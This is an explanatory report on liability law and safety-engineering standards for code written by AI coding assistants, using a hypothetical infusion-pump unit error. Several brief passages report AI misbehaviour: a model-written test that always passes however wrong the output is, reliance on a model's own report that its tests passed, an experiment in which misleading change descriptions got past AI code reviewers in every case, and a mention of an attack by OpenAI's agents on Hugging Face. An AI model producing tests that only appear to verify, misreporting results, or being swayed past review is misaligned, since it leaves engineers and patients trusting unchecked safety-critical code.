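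The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If the pump maker builds a volunteer's library into its firmware, the patient can sue the pump maker, but not the volunteer, for a defect in the library. Charging a price makes the supply commercial. So does asking for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

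A company that lets anyone download its model's weights would not automatically qualify for this exemption. The license must let people use, modify and redistribute the software freely, and some model licenses restrict use. A company might also release the weights to attract customers to its paid services, which could make the release commercial.

### Information that an AI system generates

The exclusion for source code may not protect the maker of a coding assistant, because the patient could argue that the assistant itself was the defective product. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) supports that argument. The Institute is an independent nonprofit whose earlier proposals influenced the Directive.

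One of its examples resembles the pump error. A person posts a recipe for a horseradish poultice to treat a skin disease, but says to apply it for eight hours instead of eight minutes. A social media platform's AI system shows the post unchanged to another user, who follows it and is hurt. The Institute compares this to printed advice, to which the EU's Court of Justice has refused to apply product liability. But if the AI system writes the recipe itself from several sources and gets the time wrong, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. The Institute reaches the same result if a badly trained system shows only the recipe with the wrong time when correct versions are available.

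A June 2026 German ruling that held Google responsible for its AI summaries fits this distinction between displaying and generating information. It supports the patient only indirectly, because responsibility for a summary's content is different from strict liability for a defective product.

### The test of who uses the software

The Directive covers software that people use online but not services as such, and it does not explain how to tell them apart. The European Law Institute proposes asking who is the main user. A person who buys a car has a product, while a person who takes a taxi receives a service from a company that uses a car. For software, the Institute suggests four questions:

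- Who chose this software for the task?
- Who decides when and how often to run it?
- Who enters the prompts or other data?
- Who is mainly responsible for checking the output?

For an ordinary coding assistant, the answer to all four questions is the pump maker. Its engineer chose the assistant, opened it, typed the request and reviewed the code. The assistant is therefore a product that its provider supplied to the pump maker. In a footnote, the Institute mentions a case in which someone asks an AI to write firmware, and the firmware damages the hardware it runs on.

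The same software can be a product in one relationship and part of a service in another. In another of the Institute's examples, a hospital's AI system wrongly reports that a patient's tissue is free of cancer. The system is a product when the patient sues its developer, but the hospital's interpretation of the result is a service. Likewise, a consulting firm that uses a coding assistant to advise the pump maker on its software provides a service, but if the firm delivers a finished routine, it may also have supplied a component.

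The test gives a less satisfactory result for autonomous agents. Suppose the pump maker hires a provider whose agent maintains the firmware, decides when to make changes, gathers its own data and checks its own work. The pump maker chose the provider, but the other three answers point mostly to the provider. Because the provider does more of the work and has more control, the arrangement looks more like a taxi ride, and the provider might escape strict liability for the service.

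An older case, *Veedfald*, could prevent that. The Court of Justice applied product liability to a defective fluid that a hospital operator had made for its own medical services. By the same reasoning, a provider could be liable as the manufacturer of an agent it built for its own use. The Institute warns that the Court might not extend *Veedfald* to software closely tied to a service. It also presents its four-question test as tentative, since only the Court can settle where the boundary lies.

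### Whom the patient can sue

The patient's easiest claim by far is against the pump maker. The patient must prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but does not have to find the faulty line of code or show that a model wrote it. It is enough to show that the pump's limit allowed ten times the maximum dose and that the overdose caused the injury. Under Article 13, the nurse's mistake does not reduce the pump maker's liability, because the nurse is a third party.

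Several rules make the patient's case easier to prove. Once the patient has made a plausible claim, a court can order the pump maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose it. A court must also presume a defect if the pump violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use. If the pump is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. The pump maker can try to rebut each presumption.

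The company that sells the coding assistant is much harder to hold liable. The patient must show that the assistant itself was defective and that the defect led to the overdose. In the original example, the assistant wrote code that matched a request that did not mention milligrams per hour. The seller could reasonably argue that the public does not expect an assistant to know how nurses on a particular ward enter doses. The claim would be stronger if the request had named both units and the assistant had still omitted the conversion. Even then, the European Law Institute cautions that errors in software are largely unavoidable and that the law does not require absolute safety.

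Causation would also be hard to prove. An engineer reviewed the code, the pump maker tested the device, and a nurse made a mistake. The Directive leaves much of the law on such chains of events to each country. It helps claimants who face excessive technical difficulty, and Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. But the patient would still have to show that the assistant was likely defective and that the defect likely caused the injury.

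If a separate company developed the model behind the assistant, the model is probably a component of the assistant. The patient would then have to show that the model, rather than the seller's instructions or other software, made the assistant defective. The patient would not have to show this if one company supplied both the model and the assistant.

| Defendant | What the patient must prove | Main difficulty |
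|---|---|---|
| Pump maker | The pump was unsafe and caused the injury | Little, if the pump's logs show the dose |
| Seller of the coding assistant | The assistant was defective, and its defect led to the injury | The request omitted the unit, and people reviewed the code |
| Separate model developer | The model made the assistant defective, and this led to the injury | The same, plus separating the model from the rest of the assistant |

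A patient may also be unable to get evidence about the model. The Directive's disclosure rule applies to defendants, so a patient who sues only the pump maker would need some other national rule to obtain the model developer's records. The disclosure rule also covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a developer that had deleted its logs in the normal course of business might have nothing to disclose.

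The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the defective product went on the market, unless the patient has already sued. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The period can end at different times for different defendants. Suppose the assistant went on the market in January 2027, the pump in June 2029, and the overdose happened in 2038. The claim against the assistant's seller would have expired in January 2037, but the patient could sue the pump maker until June 2039. A substantial modification starts a new period, so a seller that kept changing its assistant might face claims for longer.

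If several companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them. A pump maker that has paid can seek a contribution from the others, subject to national law and the contracts between them. But it would have to prove that the others were liable, which is difficult for the reasons described above.

This arrangement works well for the patient, who has one obvious defendant and does not need to understand AI. It is less effective at exposing a flaw that many products share. If 40 manufacturers used the same assistant and made the same unit error, each could lose in court without anyone asking which model wrote the code. The Directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their higher courts, but those judgments might not mention the model.

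### Products under American law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Judges often consult the *Restatements*, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts. The 1998 version defines a product as "tangible personal property" sold for use or consumption. It also includes other items if their distribution and use are similar enough. According to the European Law Institute, American courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

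In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court treated an aeronautical chart as a defective product because its two views of an airport approach appeared to share a scale but did not, which could mislead a pilot about altitude and distance. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the same court refused to treat the contents of a guide to wild mushrooms as a product, after two people relied on the book and became seriously ill. The court compared charts to a compass, a tool that people use directly, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

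The dose-limit routine is more like the chart, because a nurse depends on it to work and never reads it. Code in a programming textbook is more like the mushroom guide, because a reader has to understand it and decide how to use it. An assistant's output has features of both, since engineers can read the code but may rely on it as they would on a tool. American courts could reach a result similar to the EU's without a special rule for source code.

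Most of the recent lawsuits over AI concern psychological harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the death of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in May 2025. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and did not decide whether the app was defective. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* make related allegations about ChatGPT and their son's suicide.

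Social media cases have gone further. In *K.G.M.*, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn users. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from many claims about content that other people post, and courts disagree about whether it covers the algorithms that select such content. This protection fits a coding assistant poorly because the assistant generates the code itself.

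For an American patient, the pump maker would again be the obvious defendant, because a pump is tangible and its firmware is part of it. Federal law blocks many state claims about medical devices that received the strictest form of federal approval, but infusion pumps usually reach the market by a less demanding route, so claims about them are more likely to survive. As in Europe, the patient would have trouble proving that the coding assistant was defective.

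The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. The bill would settle whether a coding assistant counts as a product, but the patient would still have to show that a defect in the assistant led to the overdose.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that included a duty of care. The duty would be most useful against a developer that ignored a known flaw, because a duty of care normally requires a company to act reasonably. The bill would also override state AI laws and, depending on the wording, could remove some of the state claims that injured people rely on now.

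### The dispute over reviving AI liability rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. It would have harmonized rules on disclosing evidence and the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

The European Parliament debated the proposal's withdrawal on October 22, 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring the proposal back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and she wanted a law that also covers AI testing and development.

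Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Kokalari also argued that Europe cannot shape global rules while its developers fall behind American and Chinese competitors, as Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that the Commission had supported the proposal but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered parts of the problem.

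Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out that fines under the Act do not compensate victims and that fault and causation remain hard to prove. This is a good answer to Kokalari's claim that the Act is enough. Van Sparrentak's charger comparison is less convincing as an argument for the old proposal, because the Product Liability Directive already makes companies strictly liable for defective AI software. There is also a case for waiting to see how courts apply the new rules before adding to them.

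The case for new rules is stronger for harm during testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, says that several members of the Parliament saw gaps in the protection of people and businesses. For example, Hugging Face could not claim under the Product Liability Directive for the attack by OpenAI's agents, because it is a company and the Directive does not cover the mere exposure of data. Reviving the 2022 proposal would help such a victim only if national law already gave it a claim based on fault.

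The withdrawn directive could also have helped the pump patient if the developer knew its model often omitted unit conversions and warned nobody. The developer might then be at fault, even if a court would not call the assistant defective. To win, the patient would need the developer's internal test results, and access to evidence was one of the problems the directive addressed.

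## Safety standards: qualifying the tool or verifying its output

A manufacturer that is strictly liable for its product has good reason to find errors before selling it, and most safety-critical industries have an engineering standard for finding them. The main standards are older than coding models, but they already cover software that produces other software. Compilers and code generators, such as those that turn diagrams into source code, can insert errors that no engineer typed.

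A company can handle that risk in two ways. It can *qualify* the tool, which means collecting enough evidence that the tool works to justify dropping some checks on its output. Or it can assume the tool may be wrong and verify everything the tool produces. Aircraft makers, for example, use a qualified version of SCADE, which turns diagrams of control software into C, so their engineers can skip much of the review of the C code. Qualification is expensive, but a company does it once for each version of the tool, while it has to verify every output.

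### How ISO 26262 classifies a tool

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles. According to *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, a glossary entry from the software vendor itemis, the standard applies the same procedure to compilers, code generators and test tools, but does not require companies to qualify all of them. A company first assesses how each tool could malfunction and whether anyone would notice.

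Siemens, which sells design tools for electronics, summarizes the two ratings. Tool impact (TI) is TI1 if the company can argue that the tool could neither introduce a safety error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 in all other cases. Tool error detection (TD) is TD1 if the company has high confidence that it would prevent or detect a malfunction, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise. Together they give a tool confidence level (TCL):

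| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, while tools at TCL2 and TCL3 do, as Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains.

Suppose a car maker uses a general model to write a routine that releases brake pressure when a wheel is about to lock. If the routine releases too much, the car may not stop in time, so the model's impact is TI2. The detection rating depends on how the car maker checks the code. If a separate team writes tests from the requirements without seeing the code, engineers inspect every line, and drivers try the routine on a test track, the car maker can reasonably claim TD1, which puts the model at TCL1 with no need for qualification. If the car maker installs the code because of the model's report that its own tests passed, the rating is TD3 and the model is at TCL3.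 If an engineer reads the code but the same model wrote the tests, the car maker could probably defend TD2 at best.

The model is the same in every version of this example, so TCL1 doesn't mean the tool is good. A poor coding model gets the same level as an excellent one if the checks around it are strong enough.

At TCL3 the car maker would need evidence about the model itself. ISO 26262 accepts four kinds: a record of successful use, an assessment of how the vendor developed the tool, tests of the tool against its requirements, and development of the tool under a safety standard. Braking software usually falls in the strictest of the standard's four integrity levels, where the standard favors the last two kinds of evidence. A model's use by millions of programmers would count for less.

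### Aviation and industrial control

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe judge airborne software by DO-178C. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that the standard sets objectives and lets the company choose its development process. The number of objectives rises with the severity of a possible failure, from 26 for Level D software to 71 for Level A software, whose failure could cause a crash. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists several objectives for written requirements, which must be accurate, consistent, verifiable and traceable to the requirements for the whole system. These objectives apply equally to work done by a person or a model.

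Under DO-178C, a company must qualify a tool only if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required activity without verifying the tool's output. A companion document, DO-330, sets five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. A tool that writes Level A code needs TQL-1, which is about as demanding as the standard for Level A software itself. A tool that only checks code can miss an error but can't insert one, so it usually needs TQL-5. It may need TQL-4 if the company also uses it to justify skipping other checks. It would therefore be easier to get a model approved for reviewing code than for writing it, but a company could not simply replace its human reviewers with an unqualified model.

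IEC 61508, a general standard that covers much industrial equipment, classifies tools slightly differently. Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* describes its three classes, which depend on whether a tool can introduce errors or fail to detect them. A text editor is T1, a test tool is T2 and a compiler is T3. A coding model is T3 whenever its output ends up in the product, even if engineers check every line. The company then needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification. If it has no such evidence, it needs effective measures to control the errors the tool causes.

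| Standard | Coding model with full, independent verification | Coding model without it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TCL1, no qualification | TCL3, qualification |
| DO-178C and DO-330, Level A | No qualification | TQL-1 |
| IEC 61508 | T3, with verification as the control measure | T3, with evidence that the model meets its specification |

### What IEC 62304 asks of the pump maker

The infusion pump's software falls under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software. The standard sorts software into three safety classes but has no scale of tool levels. The dose-limit routine is in Class C, the strictest, because its failure could kill a patient.

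For Class C software, the pump maker must plan its development methods and tools, write down the requirements, design each unit in detail, set acceptance criteria for the code, and test the result. The requirements must cover inputs and their ranges, and the criteria must cover matters such as boundary conditions and fault handling. The pump maker must also be able to trace each safety measure from the hazard that prompted it to the test that shows it works.

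That last duty gives the maker its best chance of catching the unit error. IEC 62304 relies on ISO 14971, a separate risk management standard that requires the maker to consider foreseeable misuse. Entering a dose in the wrong unit is a well-known cause of overdoses. If the maker's analysis includes it, the dose limit becomes the control for that hazard, and someone has to test whether it stops a nurse who enters 60 milligrams per hour. That test is based on how nurses might enter a dose rather than on the code, so it doesn't matter that the engineer's request left out the unit.

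IEC 62304 has special rules for "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP). The term covers generally available software that was not developed for the medical device, and older software without adequate development records. The maker must specify what it needs from such software and check published lists of its known faults. The dose-limit routine does not fit this category well, because the engineer requested it for this pump and nobody publishes a fault list for it. The safer course is to treat it as the maker's own code and apply all the Class C requirements. If the maker pastes in the code and keeps no development records, the routine might later count as SOUP.

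The standard also requires control over the versions of tools and settings that could affect the software. This is simple for a compiler, because the software's maker can keep a copy on a disk for ten years, but hard for a model that runs on another company's servers.

### Why general models are hard to qualify

A qualified tool needs a precise description of what it does. According to a presentation hosted by LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project, this description should cover the tool's intended uses, inputs and outputs, configuration options, behavior under abnormal conditions, known problems and their workarounds, and changes between versions.

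A compiler's developers can specify correct output because the programming language has a definition, and the compiler is wrong if its output behaves differently. A general model has no equivalent definition because its task is whatever the engineer types. Each request is a new specification, often an incomplete one. TQL-1 would also require the model's developer to trace the tool's design back to its requirements, and nobody can do that for billions of trained parameters.

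A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the same request can also produce two different routines. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026), a presentation from the embedded software company Wind River, argues that probabilistic results fit poorly with a qualification process built around predictable tools. A company could instead test the model statistically. By the approximation used earlier for Utah's prescription pilot, it would need about 3,000 representative requests without a serious error to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Someone would have to check all 3,000 answers properly, and the result would apply only to requests like those in the test.

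The qualification would also apply only to the version of the model that was assessed. A vendor can change a hosted model, its system prompt or its filters without telling customers, whereas under IEC 61508 a company should assess each new version of a tool. This is the easiest of the problems to solve, because a company can download an open-weight model and freeze it, along with its settings. The coding assistant that AUMOVIO tested was built partly on such a model, Qwen3-32B.

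Narrowing the task would help with the missing specification. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) recommends training separate models for specific uses, with evidence for each use. Seres, whose company Astra Labs sells software for tracking this kind of evidence, considers DO-330 qualification of language models currently infeasible. A frozen model that writes only one type of function, from a fixed form that includes units, would be a more realistic candidate for qualification than a general assistant. It would also be much less useful, and an ordinary code generator might do the same job.

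### Derived requirements

Programmers constantly make decisions that their instructions don't cover. The aviation software standard DO-178C has a formal procedure for the important ones. It calls a requirement *derived* if it arises during software development and either can't be traced directly to a higher-level requirement or goes beyond what the higher-level requirements specify. Developers must record each derived requirement, explain why it exists and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft, since a choice that looks harmless in the code may be dangerous in flight.

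A sample function in *Generation and Verification* shows how such decisions arise. One of its requirements is to check that an engine's speed stays between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute, and the requirement's number appears in a comment beside the check. The function also stops early if it receives no data, which is sensible programming, but the comment there has no requirement number. If no higher-level requirement covers this behavior, someone needs to decide whether stopping early is safe and what the rest of the engine software will do next.

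The pump's unit error comes from a derived requirement that nobody recorded. The routine compares the nurse's number directly with the table, so every entry must be in micrograms per minute. An engineer who wrote the comparison by hand might have noticed this assumption, though many would not. When a model writes it, the decision to use that unit can enter the product without anyone having made it.

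The pump maker could ask the model to list its assumptions. The list would probably be useful, but it might be incomplete, and a reviewer who has it may stop looking for what is missing. A better precaution is to have someone go through the code and match every condition and constant to a requirement. Anything left over is either a derived requirement or a mistake. For a 20-line routine, this might take an hour.

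Checking code against its requirements becomes less reliable if a model also writes the requirements. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) presents a system that uses fine-tuned language models to generate both high-level and low-level requirements for airborne software. If a model put the same wrong unit in the requirement and the code, comparing the two would not reveal the error.

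### Whether verifying the output is enough

There is a strong argument that none of these difficulties matters if engineers verify all the output, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts much of it. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a company may not need to qualify a tool if it fully and independently verifies the tool's outputs. If the company relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA wrote, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

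In aviation, other people already check the code that engineers write. Nobody qualifies an engineer under DO-330, the standard for qualifying software tools, although engineers have no specification and produce different code on different days. It would be odd to reject a routine that has passed every check required of human code only because a model wrote it.

This argument is right in principle, but it holds only if the output is verified "fully" and "independently". Seres gives an example of a test that meets neither condition. An engineer asks a model to write a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test runs the function, then runs it again to get the "correct" answer, and checks that the two results match. It will pass however wrong the temperature is, and a report would still count it as successful.

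The AUMOVIO project was designed to avoid some of this. Its researchers argue that the model that wrote a piece of code is badly placed to judge whether the code needs scrutiny, so they gave developers a checking tool to run whenever they liked. Nine developers tried the assistant for two weeks. The checks only searched for patterns in the text and left out rules that depend on how data moves through a program, so a high score falls well short of full verification. Generated C scored better on these checks than production code by AUMOVIO's own engineers, but the researchers attribute this to how the checks score code, not to the generated code being better.

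Companies increasingly use AI for the review, according to a report on coding assistants by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and security databases. This also puts independence at risk, because a second model may miss the same errors as the first. The second model may also be easy to mislead. *Generation and Verification* cites an experiment by Mitropoulos and colleagues in which the description of a code change swayed automated reviewers. An attacker who could practice on a copy of the review system got past it in every case tested.

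### Review when there is much more code

Human review also has limits. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on readable code, announced that he no longer read the code his AI agents wrote and relied on extensive tests and other constraints. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, found this alarming at first but then conceded that code reviews, though among the more effective ways to find bugs, still miss some. Martin has since partly retreated from his approach, which would be hard to reconcile with ISO 26262 in any case, because the standard highly recommends that people inspect braking software's code as well as test it.

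To illustrate what could happen as models write more code, suppose a team produces code with 10 flaws per 1,000 lines and its reviewers find 80% of them.

| | Lines per week | Flaws | Share found | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using a model | 2,000 | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Four times the code, equally careful review | 8,000 | 80 | 80% | 16 |
| Four times the code, hurried review | 8,000 | 80 | 50% | 40 |

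If the reviewers have the same number of hours as before, the last row is more realistic than the middle one. They would have to find 95% of the flaws to miss only four again. The model could also offset the hurried review, but only by making a tenth as many mistakes per line.

The car maker claimed TD1 because its engineers could be expected to catch the model's errors. If the engineers now have four times as much code to read, that claim may no longer be true, and the model should move to TCL2 or TCL3 even though the model itself has not changed. A sensible rule would tie the TD1 rating to a maximum amount of generated code per reviewer.

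Safety-critical projects have some protection against hurried review. In automotive work, engineers must review each change and trace it to a requirement before it can enter the product, so a surge of generated code should first create a backlog. But a long backlog also puts pressure on reviewers to hurry. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) treats both over-reliance on language models and unjustified rejection of useful tools as risks in safety engineering. It sorts uses partly by the model's autonomy and how observable its output is. A short dose-limit routine is easy to observe, and verifying it fully is quite feasible. Both are less likely when an agent rewrites half the pump's firmware overnight.

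### The safety element out of context

Suppliers often develop a part before they know which product it will go into. ISO 26262 allows this and calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The supplier of a microcontroller, for example, assumes certain safety requirements and operating conditions, develops the chip to meet them, and states the assumptions in its documentation. The car maker then checks whether those assumptions hold in its vehicle. If one doesn't, the car maker has to change its design or the supplier has to change the chip.

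This looks promising for a general model, whose developer also sells it without knowing how customers will use it. McDermid and colleagues see a resemblance between analyzing such an element and the capability tests that AI developers run. But their experience with the electric motor gave them reservations about the method even for simple hardware, and a general model has far more possible uses. Its developer could state assumptions broad enough to cover them all, such as "a qualified person checks the output", but that would leave the customer to do the whole job. A model that runs on a server while an engineer writes code also falls outside the definition, because it is a tool and not an element of the car.

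A generated library is a much better candidate. Suppose a supplier uses a model to write a small library of dose-limit functions, verifies it and sells it to pump makers. Its documentation might include these assumptions:

- The dose rate and the limit are both in micrograms per minute.
- The pump calls the function before every change of rate.
- If the function reports an error, the pump stops.

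A pump maker that checked the first assumption against its own keypad would find the unit error before writing any code. McDermid and colleagues' reservation applies less here, because a function with two inputs can be used in fewer ways than a motor. The supplier would still have to find all the assumptions in the generated code, which is the same work as finding the code's derived requirements.

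The library would also concentrate the risk. If 40 pump makers bought it, an undetected flaw would be in all their pumps. But the supplier would know its customers and could send them a correction, whereas 40 makers that each asked a model for a routine might share a flaw without knowing it. For common safety functions, one carefully verified library seems preferable.

### What regulators and standards bodies said in 2025 and 2026

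EASA's statement on verified output is the clearest recent position, but it came in a discussion paper and isn't binding. The agency's 2024–2027 phase of work includes a program on trustworthy AI tools (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*), but much of its other work concerns AI that operates in aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released its latest draft guidance, which extends to advanced automation where the human user may not be present.

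EASA also warned in its September paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The warning was about human oversight of AI systems in general, but it applies equally to code review. Charrier had concluded in June that a human would have to stay in the loop until the qualification standard is updated. The two positions are compatible if the human has the time, independence and knowledge to find an error.

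The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) raised the subject earlier, in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It suggested that language models might eventually develop software, test it and trace requirements more reliably than people do, but noted that they can invent material or ignore some criteria. It insisted that responsibility stays with the designer and never passes to the AI. The FAA planned a draft policy by the end of 2024 that would ask applicants to disclose early if they intended to use AI in their systems or to prepare documents. As of September 28, 2026, it had no draft aircraft certification policies open for comment, according to *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* (2026).

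In *BWB and AI*, a commentary on an aircraft that JetZero is designing with AI, the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions found no FAA rule or advisory circular for assessing such a design. JDA expects the FAA to hold AI output to the existing safety requirements for any final design, and not to accept it in place of engineering judgment. A company may also be able to use an alternative to DO-178C, because a joint EASA and FAA task force has published twenty criteria for judging alternative standards.

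A forthcoming aviation standard, ED-324, will probably not settle whether to qualify the tool or verify its output, because it covers aircraft products that contain AI. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, were aiming for June 2026. The date has since slipped to the end of that year, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from ELISA, a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems.

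The car industry has a similar gap. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems in road vehicles. Ordinary vehicle code written by a model, the equivalent of the dose-limit routine, is a different problem.

The document most likely to address this question is ISO/IEC TS 22440, which covers functional safety and AI in any industry. BSI, the British standards body, says its scope includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. ELISA reported in June 2026 that the draft had an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Companies are already preparing for it. Perforce, which sells code-checking software, has held a webinar with Validas on its emerging requirements. It is a technical specification that gives guidance, so regulators would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

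Medical regulators have focused on AI inside devices. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025, for instance, covers device functions that use AI. A pump with conventional firmware falls outside that guidance even if a model wrote all of it, so the pump maker has to rely on IEC 62304 and its own risk analysis.

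## How far finished code can be checked on its own

If the pump maker could show that the finished dose-limit routine is safe, it would hardly matter which model wrote it. The maker would not need to qualify the model as a tool, and duties on the model's developer would matter mainly for outputs that nobody can check as thoroughly. The strength of this argument depends on what the maker means by "safe" and how much of the pump the check covers.

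### What tests, static analysis and proofs establish

Suppose the engineer notices the missing unit conversion and asks the model to add it. The new routine multiplies a dose entered in milligrams per hour by 1,000 and divides by 60 to get micrograms per minute. The maker tests it with 60 milligrams per hour and a limit of 100 micrograms per minute. The routine calculates 1,000 micrograms per minute and blocks the dose.

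The routine is still flawed because it stores the result of the multiplication in 16 bits, which cannot hold a number above 65,535. Larger results wrap around and start again from zero. An entry of 66 milligrams per hour gives 66,000, which is stored as 464, and dividing by 60 and dropping the fraction gives 7. The routine compares 7 with the limit of 100 and lets the pump deliver 1,100 micrograms per minute.

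A test shows only that the code worked for one input, while a proof covers every input its specification describes. Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a bug found by testing is easy to confirm, whereas one mistake in the definitions behind a proof can invalidate a claim about all inputs.

Static analysis can also cover many inputs at once. Some analyzers calculate the range of values each variable can take, and could warn about the multiplication. But they would not have noticed the missing conversion in the original routine. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, where software breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. The four included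 having a model review the source code and having it attempt an informal proof, according to Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026).

| Check | Would it find the missing conversion? | Would it find the wraparound? |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 60 milligrams per hour | Yes | No |
| Static analysis | No | Often |
| Proof that the routine never crashes | No | No |
| Proof that no permitted dose exceeds the limit, in any unit | Yes | Yes |

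The maker could test every possible input to a routine this small. With 65,536 possible entries, two units and 200 drugs, there are about 26 million combinations, which a computer could run in seconds. That would be as good as a proof if the tests computed the right answers independently and the routine kept no memory of earlier entries. The method soon becomes impractical for larger inputs. Two 32-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

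### Writing down the dose limit

A proof needs an exact statement of what the code must do. For the original routine, the engineer might have written:

For every drug d and entry x, if the routine permits x, then x ≤ L(d)

Here L(d) is the drug's limit. The original routine satisfies this property perfectly, so a proof checker would have approved the code that allowed a tenfold overdose. The property needs the unit, u:

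For every d, x and u, if the routine permits x, then k(u) · x ≤ L(d)

The factor k(u) converts the entry to micrograms per minute, so it is 1 for an entry already in that unit and 1,000/60 for one in milligrams per hour. The original routine fails this version because it permits 60 milligrams per hour.

A routine that blocked every dose would satisfy the requirement to block doses above the limit, but it could harm a patient who needed the drug. The maker should therefore also require the routine to permit every dose within the limit.

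### Proof-carrying code

The maker does not have to trust whoever writes the proof. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed a way for an operating system to run code from an untrusted source. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, then set out the method in more detail in 1997. It works as follows:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations that the code may perform, what will be true when it starts and what must be true when it finishes.
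2. The author supplies the code together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software derives a logical statement from the code itself. If that statement is true, the code obeys the policy. A proof checker then confirms that the author's proof establishes the statement.
4. The recipient runs the code as often as it likes, with no further checks while it runs.

For the pump, the policy would contain the two dose requirements. The model would have to prove that whenever the routine's calculated rate is within the limit, the true rate is too. This can't be proved for the 16-bit version, because 66 milligrams per hour is a counterexample. Using 32 bits would fix the wraparound, but the proof would still fail because the division drops the remainder. With a limit of 16 micrograms per minute, the routine would permit an entry of 1 milligram per hour, because it would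 round the true rate of 16.67 down to 16. Comparing 1,000 times the entry with 60 times the limit avoids the division, and the proof then succeeds.

The recipient needs to trust only the policy, the software that derives the statement, and the checker. Necula reports that the checker's rules can be implemented simply in a couple of pages of code. Most tampering with the code or the proof makes the check fail, and any altered code that passes still obeys the policy. Running code without repeated checks also saves time. Necula's proven packet filters, which select network messages for an application, were ten times faster than equivalent filters that the system interpreted and checked as they ran.

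Necula doubted that authors could produce such proofs for programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would one day generate them. Language models offer another way. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that they are especially well suited to writing proofs, because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. This is a good argument, and it holds even for a poor model, though a poor model would fail more often.

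### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification startup, announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the proofs as a response to AI that can now easily find and exploit software bugs.

The project started from fuzz tests that Google's OSS-Fuzz already had for these libraries. Fuzz tests feed a program many automatically generated inputs and check for failures. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a property of the compiled program, Claude wrote a proof, and a checker called Rocq verified it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library.

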